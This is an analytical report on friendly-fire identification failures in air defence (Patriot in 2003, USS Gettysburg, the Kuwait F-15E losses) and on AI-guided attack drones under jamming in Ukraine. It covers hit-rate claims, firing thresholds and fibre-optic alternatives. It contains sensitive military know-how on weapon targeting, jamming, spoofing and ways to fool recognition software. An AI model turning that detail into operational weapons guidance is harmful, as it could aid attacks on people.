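Evidence from 2026 suggests that interceptor stocks explain more of the results than automation does. Ukraine stopped most slow drones with cheap interceptors, guns, aircraft, missiles and jamming, much of it under human control. It did worst against ballistic missiles, because it lacked interceptors for them. Jet drones could make automation more important, because they may leave a pilot time for only one attempt. Before paying for faster software, a buyer should find out whether the defence ran out of time or interceptors first in the last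 large raid it faced.

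## Checking identification of friend and enemy in crowded airspace

The calculations above include only weapons and decoys, but in war much of the air traffic is friendly. Even with enough time and interceptors, a defence must therefore identify which tracks not to engage. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and also shot down two coalition aircraft.

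### How a system decides what a track is

A radar track gives an object's position, height and speed, from which the system has to work out what the object is. The most direct check is identification friend or foe (IFF). A battery, ship or fighter sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The transponder may be broken or accidentally switched off, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* points out, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty.

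Software also compares the track's speed and path with those of known threats. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while an anti-radiation (anti-radar) missile flies straight at the radar. Planners reserve corridors for returning aircraft, so an object's position and timing also help identify it. Units share what they know over data links such as Link 16, the radio network that connects US and allied aircraft, ships and batteries.

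The operator then weighs all this against the flight schedule and any radio calls. Unlike a missile battery, a fighter pilot can also fly close enough to see the aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot explains that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should do this.

### Why more tracks weaken every check

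Even a very reliable IFF system will eventually fail if it makes enough checks. If one check in a thousand fails, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 checks is 63 per cent. Replies from aircraft flying close together can also overlap at the receiver.

Flight profiles also become less distinctive. With more friendly aircraft in the air, more of them will be descending quickly towards a base or ship, much as an attacking missile would. Corridors work only while pilots can keep to the plan, and a raid forces commanders to redirect aircraft at short notice.

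Sharing data adds errors. Two radars rarely place the same aircraft at exactly the same position, so software has to decide whether two reports describe one object or two. If both radars detect ten objects, there are 100 possible pairings, and with 100 objects there are 10,000. When the software fails to match two reports of the same object, a duplicate track appears, and the friendly label may stay with only one of the copies. When it matches the wrong reports, it can label an enemy as a friend or a friend as an enemy. Interference can also create a track where there is no object.

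Operators also have less time to check each identification when the airspace is crowded. An operator with 20 tracks to judge in the three-minute window of the earlier example has nine seconds for each, hardly enough to radio another unit. Crews therefore rely most on the software's labels in crowded airspace, even though the labels are least reliable there.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), named after the US Army's human-factors programme, reports that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit the US Navy F-18 discussed above as an example of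 automatic mode, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had shown the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of the aircraft's IFF. The Register (2004) reports that the inquiry also described the US troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology, and said they lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

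The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign and found problems well beyond one transponder. The military's IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Data links between Patriot, warships and radar aircraft were so inadequate that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It also recorded a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

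The error rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, but the losses come to about one in 20,500 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny failure rate could cause a loss. A maker could truthfully advertise extremely rare misidentification even if nearly a fifth of the system's engagements were against friendly aircraft.

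According to Hawley, earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully corrected the fault and trainers had not taught crews about it. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to follow everything else in the air.

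The Army afterwards rewrote much of the software and tried out a coordination centre at battalion level, so that two people in a van would no longer have to make the decision alone. It also began revising training to emphasise judgement over drills. In a 2006 operational test of the new software, however, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions behind them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still too frequent. Hawley, whose team helped evaluate the test, also found that the unit taking part had been poorly trained, so the test can't show how much the software and the crew each contributed to the errors.

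### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The US Navy cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and anti-ship missiles at them. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation.

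On 21 December the carrier's jets attacked targets in Yemen, and Link 16 then failed for about three hours. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, so commanders sent some of the strike jets to intercept drones and missiles instead. By the time the last jets came back, observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was having problems.

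Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes displaying old replies or not connecting a reply to the right track. A new watch that did not know about the fault took over while the jets were returning (The Washington Times (2025)). Because of the fault, the combat system showed two of the jets as "unknown", and the ship's team misidentified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. The lack of a friendly reply was weak evidence that the jets were hostile, since the faulty IFF could also explain it.

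The captain decided to fire, and shortly before midnight GMT the cruiser Gettysburg launched two missiles. The first hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

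Investigators blamed the captain most heavily. They found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, and found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. It leaves out the IFF and Link 16 faults, so anyone who read only the summary would think the failure was almost entirely human.

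The equipment faults affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' Aegis combat system (The War Zone). It also started 15 training initiatives and set up an office to ensure that future training includes lessons from accidents. The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether these measures address the causes.

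Automation contributed to this loss by giving the crew wrong information, but a person decided to shoot. Human approval, the usual remedy for Patriot's failures, was already required. A crew without any automated identification would probably have done no better on a night with so many aircraft and so little voice coordination. Working IFF, or an on-screen warning that it had failed, might have prevented the shot.

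### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first statement from the US command for the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not say whether the shots came from the ground or the air.

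Many readers took "air defenses" to mean missile batteries, and some of them blamed AI. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) claimed that the consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. The article mentioned a competing report about a fighter and acknowledged that the cause might never be known, but its headline presented the incident as a warning about AI.

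In the competing report, three people familiar with initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. The War Zone could not confirm this, but its article *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) describes the damage as consistent with it. One F-15E fell with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, which points more to a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind than to a large ground-launched one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's own sources also said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

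The fighter account is the better supported of the two, though it rests on anonymous officials and footage of the damage. There appears to be no official finding on who fired or why. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service had listed all three as friendly-fire losses. That classification confirms which side fired but does not establish the cause.

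No public evidence shows what appeared on the pilot's or any battery's display, whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, or whether anyone tried to identify the jets by eye. Kuwait said it had taken "joint technical measures" afterwards but didn't describe them. Without that evidence, the case can't be counted as a failure of AI or of Patriot's older automation. If the fighter account is right, the case would show that a pilot can make the same mistake three times in a row without a machine choosing the targets.

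The loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz in early December 2026 calls for the same caution. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that investigators are considering friendly fire but have not ruled out enemy fire or mechanical failure. A US official told CNN that near misses of this kind are common there, because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to stop them.

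### Where to set the firing threshold

No identification system can be certain, so someone has to choose how much evidence is enough to fire. Firing on less evidence lets fewer weapons through but kills more friends. Suppose *p* is the probability that a track is hostile, L is the harm done by a weapon that gets through and F is the harm of shooting down a friend. Leaving aside the cost of the interceptor, firing does more good than harm when:

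p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + L)

If a commander considers losing a friendly aircraft nine times as bad as letting one weapon through, the battery should fire only when it is more than 90 per cent sure the target is hostile. If the weapon could sink a crowded ship and the two harms are about equal, 50 per cent is enough.

How far a battery can trust a missile label depends on the number of friendly sorties and enemy missiles, as well as on the software's accuracy. If the software recognised every missile and mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, the 2003 traffic of 41,000 sorties and nine missiles would produce about four false missile labels and nine correct ones. A missile label would then be right 69 per cent of the time. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, it would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. A battery that required 90 per cent certainty before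 firing could therefore rely on the label alone in the second case but not in the first. The Defense Science Board made a similar criticism of Patriot, saying that its automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but matched the conditions of 2003 poorly.

Requiring several kinds of evidence protects friends but delays or prevents some justified shots. In the hypothetical raid below, a ship faces 40 missiles while 60 friendly aircraft are nearby. Its IFF fails to recognise 5 per cent of friends. Judged by how they fly, 20 per cent of the friendly aircraft and 95 per cent of the real missiles look like missiles. A second unit confirms 80 per cent of those real missiles in time and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the friends as missiles.

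| The ship fires if a track | Missiles not fired at | Friends fired at | Friends fired at if the ship's IFF fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives no friendly reply | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| gives no reply and flies like a missile | 2 | 0.6 | 12 |
| does both, and a second unit agrees | 9.6 | 0.06 | 1.2 |

The last column matters because a fault in the ship's own equipment cuts off the friendly replies from every aircraft at once. The figures also assume that the checks fail independently, but on Gettysburg the IFF, the data link and the radar picture had all deteriorated, so each check gave less protection when another failed.

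Checking identification also takes time. If the battery in the earlier example spent the first 60 seconds of its three-minute window on identification, it could fire 24 shots instead of 36.

The pressure to lower the threshold for firing is greatest just after a weapon has got through. On 1 March, the day before the F-15E losses, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Kuwaiti forces were on edge the next morning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But an Army review, described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), found that radar had not detected the drone. A greater readiness to fire would therefore not have saved those soldiers.

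### More automation or less

There is a strong case for engaging ballistic missiles automatically. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths.

The Gettysburg incident is another argument for automation. The crew had several signs that the jets were friendly, but nobody put them together in time. Software could check whether a supposed cruise missile had first appeared over Yemen or near the carrier, and could warn the crew when IFF replies stopped matching tracks. It could also block a shot until someone had resolved the contradiction. This kind of automation makes firing harder, so its errors would let enemy weapons through rather than destroy friendly aircraft, and a ship under heavy attack would need a way to override it.

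The argument for less automation starts with Patriot's record. Hawley writes that its developers kept turning to technical solutions, such as more AI and recognition of aircraft without transponders, while the system and its crews together remained unreliable at classifying tracks. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder because Patriot would have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time, and it recommended more operator oversight.

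Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a simpler restriction. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, since Iraq's air force was grounded. He was right, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have been enough by itself, because the software had labelled both aircraft as missiles.

The same difficulty limits how much human approval can help. Patriot's screens show the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who sees only a missile icon has little basis for questioning the identification, especially in ten seconds. Human approval works as a check when the operator has information that the software hasn't used, such as a radio call from the pilot or an up-to-date list of aircraft still to land.

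The 2003 and Gettysburg findings support automating the comparison of evidence more widely than the decision to fire. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when many missiles are arriving and few friendly aircraft are nearby, and hardest when a handful of missiles arrive among thousands of friendly flights. A force that switches automatic fire on and off must also make sure its crews know which mode they are in, as the F-18 case showed.

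## Assessing AI guidance under jamming and spoofing

The radio faults on Gettysburg were accidental, but in Ukraine both armies deliberately block and falsify radio signals to stop each other's drones. An attack drone may rely on signals for the operator's commands, the video it sends back, and satellite navigation. Software can replace each of these signals for part of a flight, so a claim that a drone resists jamming means little unless the seller specifies which signal the drone can lose and during which part of the flight.

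### What jamming takes away

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles that show live video from the drone's camera. A jammer can block the pilot's steering commands. It can also block the video, and then the pilot can't see where the drone is going even if commands still get through. Basic FPV drones have no satellite navigation receiver to jam, but drones that fly tens or hundreds of kilometres usually need one. Spoofing can harm those drones more than jamming, because a drone that loses its position can switch to a backup, while one that receives a false position may keep flying the wrong way.

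CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes two kinds of Russian jammers. Portable jammers protect a circle of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun and cut a drone's link to its pilot during the final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas and form a strip about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Hills and buildings can also cut the link when a drone flies low behind them.

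*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on a former Slovak officer's six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. By his count, enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about brought down about 3 per cent more, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent.

### Navigating without satellites

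A drone can estimate its position from its own movement. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and visual odometry compares successive camera images to work out how far the drone has moved. Both methods add up many small movements, so their errors accumulate. If the error were 2 per cent of the distance flown, a drone would be two kilometres off course after flying 100 kilometres.

Terrain matching corrects this by comparing the camera's view of roads, rivers and landforms with satellite images stored on board. A good match gives the drone a fresh position, and jamming and spoofing don't affect the images because they don't arrive by radio. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones use this method on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Ukraine's defence ministry says its "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front,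 use the same technique (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*).

All camera-based navigation needs a clear view of distinctive ground. The US company Skydio told CSIS that its visual navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera picked up too few features from higher up, and that it later raised the limit to 300 metres. Cloud is a harder problem to solve. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew who chose a clear day to fly an HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing. The sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew aborted the mission.

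Better accuracy under jamming is not enough to show that a weapon's AI works, because some defences against jamming need no AI. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruise-control mode that holds a drone's height, speed and direction so that it can cross a jammed zone and the pilot can regain control on the far side. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute this to upgraded satellite navigation.

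### Following a target and recognising one

Many drones sold as AI drones only follow a target that a person has already chosen. With VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, finds a vehicle in the video and activates the lock. The drone then dives at the vehicle without further commands. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module costing $50 to $100 that works in much the same way. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the vehicle. One algorithm then tracks the vehicle while another flies the drone.

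A tracker can follow a target without identifying it. The simplest kind stores the pattern of pixels inside the square, finds the closest match in the next frame and steers towards it. It would follow a bush just as steadily if the pilot had marked one. Because the pilot has to recognise the target, the control and video links must work until the tracker locks on.

Recognition software finds the target itself. ZIR, another Ukrainian module, detects infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, and its maker says it can lock on from a kilometre away. A drone with this ability could still attack if it lost its link before anyone had seen the target, but it could also attack the wrong vehicle with nobody able to intervene. Experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said in September 2026 that an operator is still needed, partly because an error during a long autonomous flight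 could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Several products fall between these two types. The HX-2's software picks out a possible target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone then continues alone. Middle-strike drones leave more to the software. An operator flies them to a chosen grid square, where the onboard computer takes over, recognises military equipment and marks a target. The ministry says a human always decides whether to strike, but with these drones that decision may apply to an area rather than a particular vehicle.

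Russia may have gone further. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who described Russian drones flying in groups of two to six and choosing targets without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test configurations. Overall, however, Stepanenko found that machine-vision drones on both sides still needed people to distinguish targets.

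A buyer can identify a drone that can only follow a locked target by cutting its link twice, once after the lock and once before it. Such a drone will pass the first test and fail the second.

The distance at which the software locks onto the target matters just as much. Suppose a truck carries a portable jammer with a range of 300 metres, and the drone flies at 100 km/h. The drone needs about 11 seconds to fly from the edge of the jammed area to the target. A pilot without AI can aim the drone and hope that momentum carries it there, but a truck moving at 60 km/h would travel 180 metres in that time. With AI, a pilot who can see the truck from 500 metres has about seven seconds to mark it before the link fails, and the software can then guide the drone to it. If the jammer reaches five kilometres, the link fails long before the truck is in view, and software that can only follow a marked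 target doesn't help. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by Stepanenko said in 2024 that Russia had put jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so crews struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch.

| Signal lost | Possible replacement | What the replacement still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Visual odometry and terrain matching | A clear view of distinctive ground; terrain matching also needs current stored images |
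| Control and video, after the lock | Following a chosen target | A target that stays in view |
| Control and video, before the lock | Recognising a target without the operator | A target that resembles the training images and is large enough in the picture |
| Control and video, at any time | Fibre-optic cable | An unbroken cable and a skilled pilot |

### Claimed hit rates and drones per hit

The most quoted figures come from the CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. CSIS says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. The figures are therefore an informed consensus rather than a count of launches and hits under the same conditions,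 and some of the people who agreed on them sell the systems.

Dividing one by the hit rate gives the average number of drones used per hit. The last column shows how many drones commanders must send to be fairly sure of at least one hit, which may matter more to them.

| Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (CSIS, without autonomy) | 10 | 22 |
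| 20% (CSIS, without autonomy) | 5 | 11 |
| 43% (Jajcay's team, without autonomy) | 2.3 | 5 |
| 70% (CSIS, with autonomy) | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% (CSIS, with autonomy) | 1.25 | 2 |

As with repeated interceptor shots, the last column is too optimistic where a single jammer would bring down every drone in turn.

CSIS says that autonomy reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, which is consistent with its hit rates. Its headline claim that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed fits those rates less well. The claim holds if the hit rate without autonomy is 20 per cent, but if that rate is 10 per cent, strikes become seven or eight times as likely to succeed.

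The baseline hit rate is the weakest part of the comparison, because a seller can make the same AI module look several times better by comparing it with novices instead of skilled pilots. Jajcay's team hit its target in 43 per cent of sorties using ordinary FPV drones, and he counted a hit only if the drone found the right target and its warhead exploded. Most of the targets had already been hit by another weapon, so many were probably stationary and easy to find. When he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. CSIS's interviewees put the hit rate at 10 to 15 per cent for most FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots.

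Jajcay's records allow a rough check on CSIS's figure of 70 to 80 per cent. If guidance software had saved every drone that enemy jamming brought down, and those drones had done as well as the others, his team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 62 per cent. Reaching 70 or 80 per cent would also require the software to prevent many of the pilots' mistakes, which is plausible, since even experienced pilots routinely missed or crashed into trees and power lines. But in about 10 per cent of sorties the drone hit and the warhead failed to explode, which guidance software cannot fix. CSIS's figure may also include less exact hits. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", which for a tank may mean damage instead of destruction.

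Even a much smaller improvement could pay for itself. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, put the cost of a simple targeting system at about $150 per drone in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Jajcay put the materiel for one FPV sortie at about $500, so the system adds 30 per cent to the cost. It saves money per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than 30 per cent of its starting value. A crew with a 15 per cent hit rate would need to reach 19.5 per cent, while Jajcay's team would have needed 56 per cent, so weaker crews gain most. Crews can also learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less, according to CSIS, while the basic Ukrainian course for drone pilots takes about five weeks.

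### From disappointment in 2024 and 2025 to wide use in 2026

Viktor Sakharchuk, chief executive of the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest had collapsed by June. A company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, units had configured them badly, and soldiers concluded that the guidance didn't work. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built.

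In June 2025 Stepanenko concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it, and the quadcopters then had trouble following moving targets.

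In 2025, Makarchuk explained that Ukraine was preparing for a front where pilots would have no link to their drones because the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. He was talking about drones in general, so his statement is better evidence that countermeasures were working than that AI guidance had failed. It also makes any undated hit rate, including CSIS's, less reliable, because both armies kept changing their jammers and drones.

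By mid-2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) was reporting that AI targeting had largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described, and had spread to FPV drones in 2025 and to fixed-wing middle-strike drones in 2026. In September the Ukrainian defence ministry said that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according to the ministry's figures in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

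These reports describe how widely Ukraine uses the technology more currently than the judgement of June 2025, but they don't contradict it, because it was about that moment. They are much weaker evidence of how often an AI-guided drone hits. The ministry gave no starting number for its tenfold increase, and if crews also launched ten times as many AI-guided drones, the hit rate didn't change.

The ministry's September trial is more informative because every maker faced the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A team needed two hits in at most three attempts, and six of the seven manufacturers passed. Developers had complained about moving vehicles and a distance of 500 metres in 2025, so this looks like real progress. The pass mark was low, though, because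 a drone with a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would also have a 50% chance of passing. The ministry also didn't mention jamming, smoke or cover when it described the conditions.

In field trials, new FPV drones attacked targets at up to 25 kilometres under several types of electronic warfare, and "certain solutions" completed the full cycle (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*). The ministry keeps the technology secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from AI and how much from better radios.

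### What still defeats camera guidance

In winter, Ukraine has about 14 hours of darkness a day. Jajcay found that few FPV drones had night vision and that those with it cost twice as much. Thermal cameras work in the dark, but CSIS notes that fog, rain and snow can impair both infrared and ordinary sensors. Defenders can also produce thick smoke on demand, which can hide a target from an ordinary camera.

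Cover causes a different failure. When a vehicle drives behind trees, a tracker loses the pattern it was following, and the closest remaining match may be a tree. If the vehicle reappears at a new angle, it may no longer resemble the stored pattern. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that the software has trouble in forests and can mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful once a target was burning and clearly visible. Other soldiers said it worked best on flat, open ground.

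The software can also shift its lock from the target to another object. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. An operator can't correct such an error once the link is lost. According to the commander who spoke to DW, the HX-2 also can't detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so without a human check it may waste an attack on a wreck. Russian crews have also begun painting vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse recognition software.

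The range at which a drone can recognise a target depends partly on how many pixels the target fills. Suppose an FPV camera produces an image 640 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view. A six-metre truck seen side-on from 500 metres is about four pixels wide, too few to distinguish it from a shed. At 100 metres it is about 19 pixels wide, but by then the drone is well within range of a portable jammer. Narrowing the view to 30 degrees would make the truck about 14 pixels wide at 500 metres, but the pilot would see much less of the surroundings. A higher-resolution camera avoids that trade-off but gives the onboard computer more data to process, and Ukrainian developers use small models because their drones carry inexpensive chips. CSIS and Stepanenko's source were probably describing different cameras, which may explain why CSIS reported recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat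 while the source said that FPV cameras failed at 500 metres.

Nets and guns work regardless of how a drone steers. A net over a road stops even a perfectly guided drone before it reaches the truck, and a soldier with a shotgun can shoot one down without understanding its software. Better guidance may lead defenders to rely more on nets and guns, since jamming no longer protects them during the last few hundred metres of a drone's approach.

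### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable instead of by radio, so jamming can't break the connection. The pilot keeps control until impact and can deal with a puddle or a parked wreck that would fool AI guidance software. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours, because it has no radio transmitter draining its battery.

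Russia began fielding fibre-optic drones in 2024, when neither side's machine vision was ready. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved "far more effective" than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. Stepanenko also found that both armies had turned to fibre after having difficulties with machine learning. A developer, soldiers and an outside analyst all described fibre's advantage over AI guidance in those years, so it is well attested.

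The cable can snag on obstacles, and the drone can't easily circle a target or double back without tangling it. Jajcay, who had not used a fibre-optic drone himself, reported that some pilots resisted them because they were even harder to fly than radio-controlled ones. In 2025 Ukraine was chronically short of fibre-optic drones, and one with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled drone.

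At those prices, a fibre-optic drone costs about $1,000 and an AI-guided one $650. The fibre-optic drone is cheaper per hit only if its hit rate is at least 1.54 times as high. If the AI-guided drone hits 30 per cent of the time, the fibre-optic one needs to hit 46 per cent of the time, which a good pilot might well do. If AI guidance really achieves 70 per cent, the fibre-optic drone can't be cheaper per hit, because it would need a hit rate above 100 per cent. The choice therefore depends on the AI-guided drone's hit rate, for which public evidence is poorest.

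Armies can use fibre-optic cable for short flights in cluttered terrain, where AI guidance makes most of its mistakes, and AI guidance for flights too long for a cable. Lyuba Shipovich, chief executive of the Dignitas foundation, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best against fixed, valuable targets 40 to 120 kilometres away, where friendly troops were also at less risk. StrategyPage's *Winning* claims, without giving a source, that 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian ones now use fibre. If the shares are even roughly right, AI guidance has not made the cable obsolete.

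### Western drones in Ukraine

Several Western drones sent to Ukraine had radios designed for wars against enemies who did little jamming. Skydio told CSIS that its X2 used fixed frequencies, as US military requirements from the early 2010s allowed. Russian jamming cut the drone's links and damaged the company's reputation, Skydio said. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without satellites.

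Shield AI, another US company, had a better result with its V-BAT reconnaissance drone. In a 2024 demonstration, the aircraft passed a test against seven jammers, then flew about 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery for a Ukrainian rocket strike. This account comes from Shield AI's conversations with CSIS, and the company's engineers supported the mission in the field. Ukraine later ordered more than 200 of the drones, which suggests its forces were impressed.

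Anduril, a US company that markets AI-enabled weapons, had more trouble. It sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022. Reuters later interviewed more than a dozen people, including former employees, military officials and drone operators (DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025)). Ukrainian users found that Ghost struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation (summary in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*). Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024 after it repeatedly lost its link and missed targets (Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, relaying The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025)).

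Anduril says its drones have hit a significant number of Russian targets. A spokesperson told Reuters that the documented failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, that failing in tests was intentional, and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. This is a fair defence of a company that pushes prototypes to their limits, but it doesn't explain why a combat user stopped using the product. Flight hours also don't measure how often the drones hit their targets under jamming.

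Taiwan's Altius-600M drones have since hit every target in live-fire tests at sea, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026). Anduril may have fixed the earlier faults, but a camera can also follow a target on open water much more easily than a truck among trees, so the result doesn't show that the drones would do as well on the Ukrainian front.

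The dispute over Helsing's HX-2 is better documented. In January 2026 Bloomberg published a report based on an internal German defence ministry presentation and interviews with five people familiar with the drones' performance. Only 25 per cent of the HX-2s took off in tests with Ukraine's 14th Brigade, according to BB.LV's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026). By comparison, Jajcay found that about a quarter of cheap FPV drones could not take off. Three of Bloomberg's sources said jamming near the front cut the link between drone and operator (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026)).

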